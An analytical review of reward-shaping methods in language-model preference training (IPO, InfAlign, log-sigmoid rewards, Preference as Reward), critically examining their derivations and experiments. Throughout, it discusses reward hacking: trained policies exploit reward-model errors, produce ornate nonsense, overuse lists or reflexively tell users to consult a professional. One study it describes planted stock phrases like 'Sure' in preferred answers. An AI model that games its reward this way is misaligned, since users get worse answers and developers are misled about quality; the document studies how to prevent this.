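Their last toy problem is harder to interpret. The first of four answers beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. The fourth beats every other answer 75% of the time. At λ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% preference. The log-odds do not fully explain this. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fourth answer also has the highest average log-odds, at 0.82 against 0.60 for the first. A fitted Bradley–Terry model would also rank the fourth answer highest, because with balanced data it ranks answers by average win rate. Uneven sampling of the pairs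 may have contributed.

IPO has shown little advantage over DPO in later tests on language models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tests 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five training runs per method. IPO solved 52.4% of the problems and plain DPO 49.8%. The p-value for this difference was 0.061, far above the 0.0026 threshold for significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it did worse, at 38.2%. Because mathematics problems have right answers, this test is weak evidence about how the methods compare on open-ended requests, where people's preferences are mixed.

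IPO also differs from standard RLHF in its training method, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the reward curve. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, came closer by training with PPO throughout and changing the reward. They compared the preference probability, its logarithm and its log-odds, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and two dialogue datasets. The same judge model relabelled the training pairs and measured each policy's win rate against its starting model, so training and evaluation shared a known standard. For each curve, they tried four values of λ, from 0.001 to 1, and three ways of estimating the preference probability.

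No curve was consistently best. With a Bradley–Terry reward model and λ = 0.1, the probability and the log-odds had similar win rates on one dataset (69.9% and 69.4%), but the log-odds did much better on the other (66.7% against 54.3%). Across all 24 settings, the average win rates were 59.7% for the probability, 56.6% for the log-odds and 53.0% for the logarithm, and Zhang and Ranganath found no statistically significant difference between the curves. Even replacing the learned estimate with the judge's own probabilities did not reliably help. How well PPO had minimised its training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of curve did. The policies seem to have often ended so far from their theoretical optimum that its exact location mattered little.

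### InfAlign: ranking an answer among the starting model's own

The best choice of curve can depend on how developers will use the trained model. Standard training assumes that a user sees a single sample, but a deployed system may use a procedure such as best-of-N sampling. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove that for any such procedure there is a transformed reward whose best policy achieves the highest possible win rate after the procedure, for a given KL penalty. Finding this reward exactly is impractical for a real language model, so the Google team instead calibrated the scores, transformed them to suit the procedure, and trained with PPO.

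Calibration converts a raw score into a win rate against the starting policy. For each training prompt, the starting policy writes 100 answers and the reward model scores them. A new answer that outscores 83 of the 100 has a calibrated reward of 0.83, with ties counting half.

The calibrated reward resembles the utility in IPO, but it counts a win whenever one score is higher than another. A lead of 0.01 points is a full win, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would give it a win probability close to one half. The calibrated reward therefore depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt, or applying any increasing function to the scores, leaves it unchanged, so calibration removes the need to choose a reference answer or a scale.

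The shape of the reward now depends on the starting policy's answers. It is steep at scores where those answers are common and flat where they are rare. An answer that outscores all 100 samples has a calibrated reward of 1, so the reward is saturated and no further improvement can raise it. This could become a handicap if training takes the policy well beyond its starting point. The estimates are also rough. With 100 samples, the error bound that Balashankar and colleagues give guarantees only that, with 95% probability, every answer's estimated win rate is within about 0.14 of its true value.

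If users see only one sample, the calibrated reward needs no further transformation, and its optimum is the same as IPO's. Balashankar and colleagues nevertheless report higher win rates than IPO's at a given KL divergence on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. On summaries of Reddit posts, they matched the best existing method. Since the objective is in principle the same, these gains probably come from the calibration and the training algorithm, and provide little evidence about the choice between linear and saturating rewards.

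### Why best-of-N sampling favours a convex function

Now suppose that the system draws N answers and returns the best. Write v for an answer's calibrated reward, and F(v) for the share of the trained policy's answers that rank no higher. From the formula that Balashankar and colleagues derive, the slope of the ideal transformation at v is

N² · (v · F(v))^(N−1).

At N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so the transformation is again the identity function. For any larger N, the slope rises with v. The transformation is then convex and has increasing returns, meaning that each further step up the ranking adds more reward than the last.

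The two factors in the formula explain why. A small improvement in an answer matters only if the user sees that answer, which requires it to beat the policy's other N − 1 samples. This happens with probability F(v)^(N−1). The improvement must also lift the answer above the best of N answers from the starting model, which usually ranks near the top. Improving a mediocre answer achieves almost nothing, since the system would discard it either way. With N = 4, and F(v) = v as at the start of training, the slope is 0.25 at v = 0.5 and 8.5 at v = 0.9, so a small improvement has 34 times the effect at the higher rank.

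Safety can require the opposite curve, because an attacker may send a harmful request many times and keep the worst reply. If only the worst of N answers counts, the slope becomes N² · ((1 − v)(1 − F(v)))^(N−1), which falls as v rises. The ideal transformation is then concave, and training focuses on removing the worst answers. The same human comparisons can therefore justify increasing or diminishing returns, depending on how the answers are used after sampling.

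Balashankar and colleagues approximate these ideal transformations with exponentials. In their calculations, exp(10v) was almost as good as the ideal for best-of-4, and −exp(−10v) was almost as good for worst-of-4. They could find these functions without training a language model because, in their idealised setting, the win rate and KL divergence do not depend on the reward model or the starting policy. They also examined the concave function log v. With λ = 1/(N − 1), a single draw from the resulting policy imitates best-of-N sampling. This policy is nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate, but not when the system will apply best-of-4 to its outputs.

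A function that is convex in the win rate still saturates as the raw score rises. If the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the calibrated reward v is steepest at their average. The reward exp(10v) is steepest about 1.4 standard deviations higher and then flattens, because v cannot exceed 1. The exponential therefore moves the steep part of the S-shaped curve up to where the best samples fall, but the reward remains bounded, unlike a linear reward.

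### The measured gains

Balashankar and colleagues trained versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on the three tasks. They varied λ and compared methods by their win rate at each KL divergence, so the scale of the rewards cannot explain the results. Compared with the best existing method:

- For helpfulness, exp(10v) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3%.
- For summaries, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 8%.
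- For harmlessness, −exp(−10v) raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%.

On helpfulness and summaries, the advantage was larger at N = 32. The convex functions also did better than the existing methods at values of N they were not chosen for, so a developer does not need to know N exactly. A simplified version of GRPO gave similar ordinary win rates but lower best-of-4 win rates.

These are the largest gains on each task, not averages. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, picked the winners, with no human judges. It agrees with human labels 76% to 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on these tasks. But it was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so the two may share mistakes, and some of the measured gain could come from answers that exploit those shared mistakes.

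Balashankar and colleagues also argue that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a stock phrase to the preferred answers in the training data, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, and then tested the reward models on pairs where the rejected answer had the phrase. The calibrated models kept more of their accuracy than the uncalibrated ones. This is puzzling because, ties aside, calibration cannot change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The difference may come from how the team fitted the calibrated models. The test also doesn't measure how a policy trained on these reward models would behave.

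### Is win rate the right target?

InfAlign and IPO both take win rate as their goal. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data alone supports no other. They ask what properties a measure of a policy's quality should have and settle on two. If there is one prompt, one answer and one opponent, the measure should be an increasing function of the probability that the answer wins. And if the policy mixes two kinds of answers, the measure should be the corresponding weighted average, with the same rule for mixtures of prompts and opponents. They prove that only one family of measures qualifies:

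E[H(p(y ≻ y′))],

where H is any strictly increasing function, y comes from the policy and y′ from the chosen opponent. If H is the identity, this is the ordinary win rate.

By this standard, a low loss in IPO or DPO is poor evidence of a good policy. Both train on a fixed set of answers, which may differ greatly from what the policy writes later. A policy can rank every recorded pair better and still shift its probability towards bad answers that appear in none of them. Wills and colleagues make the related point that DPO training can raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while making both less likely. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by their win rates instead of their losses.

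However, the theorem does not favour a saturating reward over a linear one, because H plays the same role as Ψ and can be chosen just as freely. If H is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the measure is the average raw score up to a constant, so a linear reward passes the test just as IPO's does. Zhang and Ranganath recognise that different functions prioritise different parts of the probability range, but they offer no rule for choosing among them.

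Choosing the ordinary win rate requires a further assumption about value. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) treat p − 0.5 as the amount of utility a person would trade to get one outcome instead of another. Under this assumption, a 100% preference is worth five times as much as a 60% preference, and the identity function is correct. But a 100% preference may also mean that everyone noticed the same trivial improvement.

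The reward also depends on the opponent. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that preferences can be circular when people prefer whichever option is better on two out of three qualities. Suppose answer A ranks first in accuracy, second in clarity and third in brevity, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A policy that always writes A has a win rate of 100% against a model that writes B and 0% against one that writes C. IPO and InfAlign both measure success against a fixed opponent, so they could reward this policy fully or not at all, depending on the opponent. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which in this example means writing each answer a third of the time.

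## A log-sigmoid reward that flattens above a reference answer

When the reward is the probability that an answer is preferred to the reference, raising that probability from 1% to 10% adds slightly less reward than raising it from 50% to 60%. This doesn't suit a developer whose main worry is bad answers. Wang and colleagues propose using the logarithm of the probability instead, which makes the first increase in reward nearly 13 times as large as the second. The reward still flattens for very good answers.

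### Sampling only good answers

Wang and colleagues arrive at the logarithm from a goal for training. They want the trained policy to match the starting policy's output after someone has removed every answer that isn't good. In principle a developer could do this by drawing answers from the starting policy, having a person check each one, and throwing away the failures. Let G = 1 mean that an answer is good. By Bayes' rule, the surviving answers have the distribution

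π′(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(G = 1 | x, y).

Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power 1/λ, so that a developer can make the selection stronger or weaker. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ), and the two expressions agree when

u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues interpreted KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes out their algebra.

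What remains is to get P(G = 1 | x, y) from a reward model. If annotators had labelled single answers as good or bad, a model fitted to those labels would output the log-odds r that an answer is good, and the utility would be log σ(r). Comparisons contain no such absolute standard, so Wang and colleagues supply one. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model this happens with probability σ(s), where s is the centred score, and the utility becomes

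u(x, y) = log σ(s) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

If p = σ(s), the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by p^(1/λ), whereas the linear reward would multiply it by the odds (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ). When λ = 1/k for a whole number k, the multiplier p^k is the chance that k independent judges would all prefer the answer to the reference. Weakening the penalty increases k, which makes the standard for a good answer stricter.

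### Nearly straight below the reference, flat above it

The slope of log σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), which is the probability that the answer loses to the reference. The slope is 0.98 for an answer 4 points below the reference, 0.5 for one level with it, and 0.02 for one 4 points above it. The reward is therefore almost linear well below the reference. The curve is concave because its slope falls steadily as s increases. The reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit.

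The upper limit gives some protection against the reward model's mistakes. Suppose an answer is only as good as the reference, but the model scores it 5 points too high. At λ = 1, this error multiplies the answer's weight by 148 under the linear reward, but only doubles it under the log-sigmoid reward. The limit also prevents the infinite normalising constant that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed rewards, because exp(u/λ) never exceeds 1.

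The log-sigmoid reward gives much less protection when the reward model underrates an answer. If the model scores the same answer 5 points too low, the linear reward divides the answer's weight by 148 and the log-sigmoid reward divides it by 75, so a good answer would lose most of its weight under either reward.

### From a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers to the same prompt, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Their odds of winning are 99 and 999, so at λ = 1 the linear reward multiplies the better answer's weight, relative to the other's, by about 10. The log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

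The table gives the factors for this step and similar ones, all at λ = 1, along with the preference probability for comparison.

| Change in the chance of beating the reference | Linear reward | Log-sigmoid reward | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10.1 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
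| 0.99 to 0.999 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

For poor answers the log-sigmoid reward behaves like the linear one, and for good answers it behaves like the preference probability.

The contrast is starker at the penalties Wang and colleagues used, all below 0.5. In the exact solution, the last step in the table would multiply the weight by about 250 billion at the weakest penalty they applied to the linear reward for helpfulness (λ ≈ 0.09), but only by 1.6 at the weakest they applied to the log-sigmoid reward (λ ≈ 0.02). At λ ≈ 0.02, though, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 would still multiply the weight by about 107. The penalty therefore affects how flat the log-sigmoid reward is in practice, and a policy can still gain a good deal above the reference when the penalty is weak.

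One reason Wang and colleagues give for wanting a small factor in their example is that a person would see little difference between the two answers if the reference is already good. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model their derivation relies on. The scores differ by 2.3 points, so the model predicts that people who compare the answers directly will choose the better one 91% of the time. Perhaps people would easily notice the difference but not care much about it, but then Wang and colleagues would need evidence of how much people care.

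Their other reason is that a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish the two answers. This seems right, because over 1,000 comparisons with the reference, one answer would lose about ten times and the other about once, and reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per answer.

### Training helpful and harmless policies

Wang and colleagues tested the reward on Anthropic's two sets of human comparisons, which contain about 44,000 pairs of answers judged for helpfulness and 42,000 judged for harmlessness. For each set, they fitted a reward model to one half and took the prompts for training the policy from the other. The reward models were built on T5-base, a small Google model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM 2-XXS, another small Google model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps,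 which they found was enough for convergence.

They trained each policy at several penalty strengths and compared the rewards at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, so differences in overall training strength can't explain the results. The log-sigmoid reward stops rising once an answer is good, so it needed weaker penalties to move the policy as far as the raw score did. For helpfulness, the penalty strength λ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw score and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid. For harmlessness, the ranges were 0.20 to 0.47 and 0.03 to 0.29.

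Two automated judges evaluated the policies. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model fitted to the same human comparisons. An answer won if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's answers for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was PaLM 2 Medium, which compared the trained policy's answer to a prompt with the starting policy's and picked the more helpful or more harmless one. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison eight times with the answers in each order and took the majority verdict.

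The log-sigmoid reward had higher win rates on both tasks, with both judges and at every KL divergence. Wang and colleagues plot these win rates as curves and do not tabulate the differences.

The T5-XXL judge may make both rewards look better than they are, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluates and belongs to the same family. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) warns that reward models with the same pretraining data may share errors, so using one to evaluate a policy may understate how far the policy has exploited the other. The PaLM judge was not trained on these comparisons, which makes the agreement between the two judges more convincing, but the experiment had no human judges.

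A win rate also favours the log-sigmoid reward, because an answer far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. A policy gets no credit for turning good answers into excellent ones. For helpfulness, the T5-XXL judge used the same percentile as the training reward. Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles, but those are also thresholds. Comparing average T5-XXL scores would have been a harder test.

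Zhang and Ranganath's later PPO experiments, which included the logarithm of the preference probability, do not reproduce the advantage.

### Fewer extreme scores and fewer stock phrases

Wang and colleagues also took pairs of policies with about the same KL divergence, roughly 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness, and scored their answers to the same prompts with the T5-base reward model. The policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward received fewer very high and very low scores.

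The slope of the log-sigmoid reward would lead us to expect the lack of low scores. Raising an answer from 2 points below the reference to 1 point below adds 0.81 to the log-sigmoid reward, while raising one from 2 points above to 3 points above adds 0.08. The linear reward adds 1 in both cases. Under the log-sigmoid reward, a policy that must limit its total KL divergence therefore does better to use it on prompts where its answers are still poor.

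The lack of very high scores is harder to interpret, because a reward that flattens at high scores would make them rarer whether or not the answers deserved them. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by T5-base score and checked each group with T5-XXL. The policies trained on raw scores showed more overoptimisation, and the difference was clearest among the highest-scoring answers. Judged by T5-XXL's scores, at least some of those high T5-base scores were exaggerated.

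More direct evidence comes from two habits that the reward models scored highly. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to write their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores tended to tell users to consult a professional, whatever the question. The log-sigmoid reward substantially reduced both habits.

To measure the second habit, Wang and colleagues searched for recurring topics in the answers of one raw-score policy, at a KL divergence of about 14. The dominant theme was advice to talk to a professional. They then counted how many of each policy's answers contained one of seven words, such as "therapist", "lawyer" or "police". This method can show that the log-sigmoid reward suppresses a shortcut that the raw score encourages. It would miss a new shortcut found only in the log-sigmoid policies, since the topic search covered only a raw-score policy. Some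 of the counted answers may also have been good advice.

### Neither centring nor the curve helps alone

The method subtracts the reference answer's score from the raw score and then applies the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues tried each step separately on the helpfulness task.

Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference to performance, as expected in theory for a linear reward. Centring the reward this way can reduce the noise in PPO's updates, so this result makes it unlikely that reduced noise explains the gains.

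Applying the log-sigmoid alone, which is the same as using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw score. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the reward can flatten on some prompts while the answers are still bad and never flatten on others.

The ablation is good evidence that a curved reward needs a reference for each prompt. It is weaker evidence for the logarithm, because Wang and colleagues tried no other saturating curve with the same references. A useful comparison would have been a reward that rises linearly up to the reference and stays constant above it. If that had done equally well, the benefit would come from flattening the reward at high scores, and the exact curve would hardly matter.

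### Where to put the reference

Wang and colleagues want the reference to represent a good answer that the policy can reach, in a range where the reward model's predictions are still informative. If the reference is too low, the reward saturates too early. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight over all the answers the policy writes, and the method reduces to linear training. *Reward Model Aggregation*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, also stressed the choice of reference values.

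For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference answers. A refusal is a natural minimum standard for harmlessness, but it would be far too easy to beat on helpfulness. For helpfulness, they replaced the reference answer with an estimated score, the 85th percentile of the starting policy's own scores on the prompt. To estimate it, they drew 64 answers to each training prompt from the starting policy, computed the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and trained two models to predict these figures from the prompt. They then calculated the percentile from the predictions, assuming the scores were normally distributed.

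They found the 85th percentile to be a good default. When they added the log-sigmoid rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they lowered the reference to the median or the 75th percentile, and said these choices were probably not optimal. The default may not transfer well to other settings. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it with another model and dataset in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, and the method did not prevent reward hacking.

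The percentile also doesn't determine how sharply the reward bends. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope falls from 0.95 for answers two standard deviations below the average to 0.28 for answers two above it. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the slope falls only from 0.65 to 0.45. Scores lie close together when judges often disagree, so the same percentile makes the reward nearly linear on questions that divide people and strongly saturating on questions where they agree.

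### Diminishing returns by definition

The derivation is sound if one accepts its goal, but the diminishing returns follow from that goal, not from any measurement of how people value improvements. The goal treats "good" as a yes-or-no property, so an answer that is almost certain to be good has almost nothing left to gain.

In the 99% and 99.9% example, changing only the reference changes the factor at λ = 1, even though the two answers and people's preferences stay the same. If the weaker of the two answers becomes the reference, it beats itself half the time by convention, the better answer beats it 91% of the time, and the factor rises from 1.01 to 1.8. If the reference is instead so strong that the two answers beat it only 0.1% and 1% of the time, the factor is 10, as it is under the linear reward.

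The log-sigmoid reward thus approaches the linear reward as the reference answer becomes impossible to beat. This somewhat weakens the claim that the log-sigmoid is the natural choice for Bradley–Terry scores, because someone who accepts the whole derivation can still train on an almost linear reward by choosing a reference that is very hard to beat.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their intuition about value with three answers to one prompt. They judge the second answer a big improvement on the first and the third only a marginal improvement on the second, although the raw scores rise by similar amounts. Many readers will probably agree, but this is one example and the researchers' own assessment. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) chose the threshold for a related reward by grid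 search. They point out that satisfaction is hard to measure and that economists estimate it from choices between goods or lotteries. But the comparisons in Anthropic's data involve no lotteries.

The unreliability of high scores is a better justification for flattening the reward, and it requires no claim about what people value. But it implies that developers should set the reference where the reward model stops being reliable, which may not be where answers become good enough for users. A developer who obtained a more accurate reward model would then have reason to raise the reference, even if users' standards had not risen.

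## A sigmoid reward that is flat at both ends

The log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit, so a terrible answer can receive an arbitrarily large negative reward. Preference as Reward (PAR), which Fu and colleagues designed to reduce reward hacking, drops the logarithm and uses the preference probability as the reward. The reward then flattens for answers much worse than the reference answer as well as for much better ones.

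### Win rate against the starting policy

For each prompt, the starting policy writes M reference answers and the reward model scores them. If the new answer has a raw score of r and the references have scores r₁ to r_M, the reward is

u = (σ(r − r₁) + … + σ(r − r_M)) / M.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to one of the references. The average estimates how often people would prefer the new answer to one from the starting policy, and it lies between 0 and 1. IPO gives answers the same utility if its comparison policy is the starting policy, so in theory the two methods have the same optimal policy. But IPO fits the policy directly to recorded choices, while PAR uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

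Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt by default and found that one worked about as well. A plain sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference, did much worse. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, the log-sigmoid also failed without a reference.

### What the lower flat part does to bad answers

The sigmoid's slope at a centred score s is σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)). This is the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by the answer's chance of winning, so the two slopes are nearly equal for answers that usually win, but the sigmoid's is much smaller for answers that usually lose.

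| Chance of beating the reference | Centred score | Slope: linear | Slope: log-sigmoid | Slope: sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At λ = 1, raising an answer's chance of winning from 1% to 10% therefore multiplies its weight by only 1.09 under the sigmoid, compared with 11 under the linear reward and 10 under the log-sigmoid. The sigmoid's small scale explains only a minor part of this gap. Scaling up the sigmoid and log-sigmoid to match the linear reward's slope of 1 at the reference changes their factors to 1.4 and 100.

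The lower half of the sigmoid also rewards risk-taking. Suppose one policy's answers to a prompt are always 2 points below the reference, while another's are 6 points below half the time and 2 points above the other half. Both average −2, so the linear reward treats them equally. The log-sigmoid gives the steady policy −2.1 and the erratic one −3.1. The sigmoid gives the steady policy 0.12 and the erratic one 0.44, because it scores a dreadful answer almost the same as a poor one. A developer who worries about rare disasters would want the steady policy to score higher.

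PAR, though, measures how bad an answer is relative to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, which serve as references. If the starting policy handles a prompt terribly, the references are terrible too, so the policy starts on the steep part of the curve. The lower flat part affects answers much worse than the references.

The sigmoid also has the advantage of protecting answers that the reward model underrates. If an answer is as good as the reference but the model scores it 5 points too low, the sigmoid divides its weight by only 1.6, while the log-sigmoid divides it by 75.

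The flat ends of a sigmoid reward can leave an algorithm with little to learn from. *SHIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes video generators, found that when sigmoid rewards were near 0 or 1, they differed so little between samples that training effectively stalled.

### Why bounds might steady the critic

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually.

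Their argument for bounds concerns the critic in PPO, which predicts the total reward still to come while the policy writes an answer. Training minimises the critic's squared error. PPO then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is roughly how much better the answer turned out than the critic predicted. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards make these totals vary so much that the critic cannot learn to predict them. The advantages then become unreliable and the policy changes too aggressively. In their training runs, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

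The loss curves are weak evidence for this. Squared error depends on the scale of the reward, so dividing every raw score by 10 would cut the critic's loss by a factor of 100 even if its predictions were no more accurate relative to the size of the rewards. A reward between 0 and 1 will nearly always produce a smaller loss than one that rises above 6.

Fu and colleagues also prove that if the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts each later token's reward. This bound is of little use for understanding actual training, because the January 2026 version of the paper lists a γ of 1, which the theorem excludes, and even a γ of 0.999 would give a bound of 1,000,000. A simpler and tighter bound comes from the fact that PPO gives the sigmoid reward only once, at the end of the answer. That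 reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, though the KL penalty adds some more. But the same limit of 0.25 applies to any reward between 0 and 1, including a linear one.

In a second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove that using σ(s) as the reward gives policy updates with less variance than any other reward with the same average. For example, suppose a person compares the policy's answer with the reference, and the policy receives 1 if its answer wins and 0 if it loses. This reward also averages σ(s), but it is noisier. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than the linear, log-sigmoid or min–max rewards, because their averages are different. It only shows that the sigmoid is better than noisier versions of itself, and the same proof would show this for a linear reward.

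### Why the reward should level off

The case for a reward that grows rapidly and then levels off is more empirical. Fu and colleagues found that low rewards were relatively safe to optimise, while high ones were prone to hacking. They compared the reward model's estimated preference for the policy's answers with the policy's win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The two agreed at first, but the win rate fell suddenly once the estimated preference passed about 0.8.

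*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its experiments, a score of 0.5 meant that an answer was as good as its reference. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than their references, and that reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores. They responded by training first on prompts where the policy scored low, and left the reward curve unchanged.

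Both findings support flattening the reward at the top but not at the bottom. If learning is safest at low scores, the reward should be steep there, as the log-sigmoid is. PAR avoids the flat lower end by starting the policy at the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The sigmoid also does not flatten very early. At a preference of 0.8, where the reward model stopped being reliable, its slope is still 64% of the maximum. PAR therefore slows the policy as it enters the unreliable region but does not keep it out. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking will happen if training continues long enough, and present PAR as a way to lengthen the period in which a developer can safely stop.

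### The Gemma test

For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and about 33,000 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers to get the starting policy. They also trained a reward model on the pairs. It picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time on test data. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, with λ at 0.005, and saved ten checkpoints.

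The experiment compared raw scores with several alternatives, including PAR, the log-sigmoid and these three:

- Mean–standard-deviation scaling subtracts the running average of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation.
- Clipping cuts off scores more than one running standard deviation from the running average.
- Min–max rescaling places each score between the lowest and highest seen so far, which become 0 and 1.

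DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a win rate, here against the starting model and corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate after one epoch | AlpacaEval win rate of the best checkpoint | MT-Bench after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 50% | 4.56 |
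| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 1.93 |
| Mean–standard-deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0% | 70.6% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 4.82 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 69.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that training had ruined the model. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores produced ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. In an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a user asked to compare the cost of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, and the policy praised Caribbean beaches and resorts instead. PAR kept a high win rate through one epoch on that dataset too.

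PAR's reported lead on AlpacaEval over the next best method, min–max rescaling, is 3.8 percentage points, or 4.4 without the correction for length. Both are smaller than the lead of at least 5 points given in the paper's abstract. The reported figures have no error ranges, so it is hard to know how much of this gap would remain in a second run.

I think the best-checkpoint column matters more than the final scores for anyone who monitors training. Fu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its win rate on their test prompts. These win rates were all roughly 69% to 72%, with raw scores doing slightly better than PAR. They say that PAR does not improve peak performance. With at most 256 test prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the best checkpoints mean little.

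PAR is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot check quality often during training. A developer with a trustworthy judge and ten saved checkpoints could have trained on raw scores, stopped early and got an equally good model.

### Scale against curvature

The min–max result is some evidence against the view that the sigmoid's curve explains PAR's performance. Min–max rescaling is linear at any moment, so an extra point of score counts the same for good and bad answers, yet it finished within 4 points of PAR. Mean–standard-deviation scaling, which is also linear at any moment, collapsed.

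For the optimal policy, the two linear methods differ only in what they divide the scores by, which acts like a change in λ. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a range of 20, and λ = 0.005. Mean–standard-deviation scaling divides the scores by 2, which gives the same optimum as raw scores with λ = 0.01. Min–max rescaling divides them by 20, which gives the same optimum as raw scores with λ = 0.1. The range of a large sample is always several times its standard deviation, so min–max rescaling always gives the reward less weight.

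Fu and colleagues' own results suggest that the strength of the penalty matters a lot. In a separate experiment with raw scores, they raised the penalty coefficient λ from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate rose while the reward model's score fell. The stronger penalty thus gave some of the protection they attribute to bounded rewards, without bounding the reward.

PAR also strengthens the effective penalty. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the reference, so for small improvements there, PAR with λ = 0.005 is equivalent to a linear reward with λ = 0.02. Four points higher, the slope is 0.018 and the equivalent λ is 0.28. The raw-score policy was also trained with λ = 0.005, so its effective penalty was between four and 57 times weaker than PAR's over this range. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each reward or compare the policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did.

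The scale of the reward probably affects the path of training as well as its endpoint. Making the reward ten times smaller changes both its balance with the KL penalty and the size of the values the critic has to predict. It does not simply make the updates ten times smaller, because Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalises the advantages.

PAR must have helped here by changing how quickly the policy moved during a fairly short run, because the theoretical limit on a bounded reward is too loose to explain its success. At λ = 0.005, that limit still allows training to multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(200), a number with 87 digits.

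Clipping is another reason to doubt that bounding the reward is enough. A clipped reward has an upper and a lower limit at any moment, yet the policy trained on it collapsed completely. The limits move with the running average of the scores, so the upper limit rises as the policy's scores rise. PAR instead compares each answer with fixed reference answers from the starting policy.

The limits in min–max rescaling also move, but this helps, because each new highest score widens the range and makes every point of score count for less. The reward is linear in the score at each step, but over the whole run it has something like diminishing returns, so min–max rescaling is not quite a linear control.

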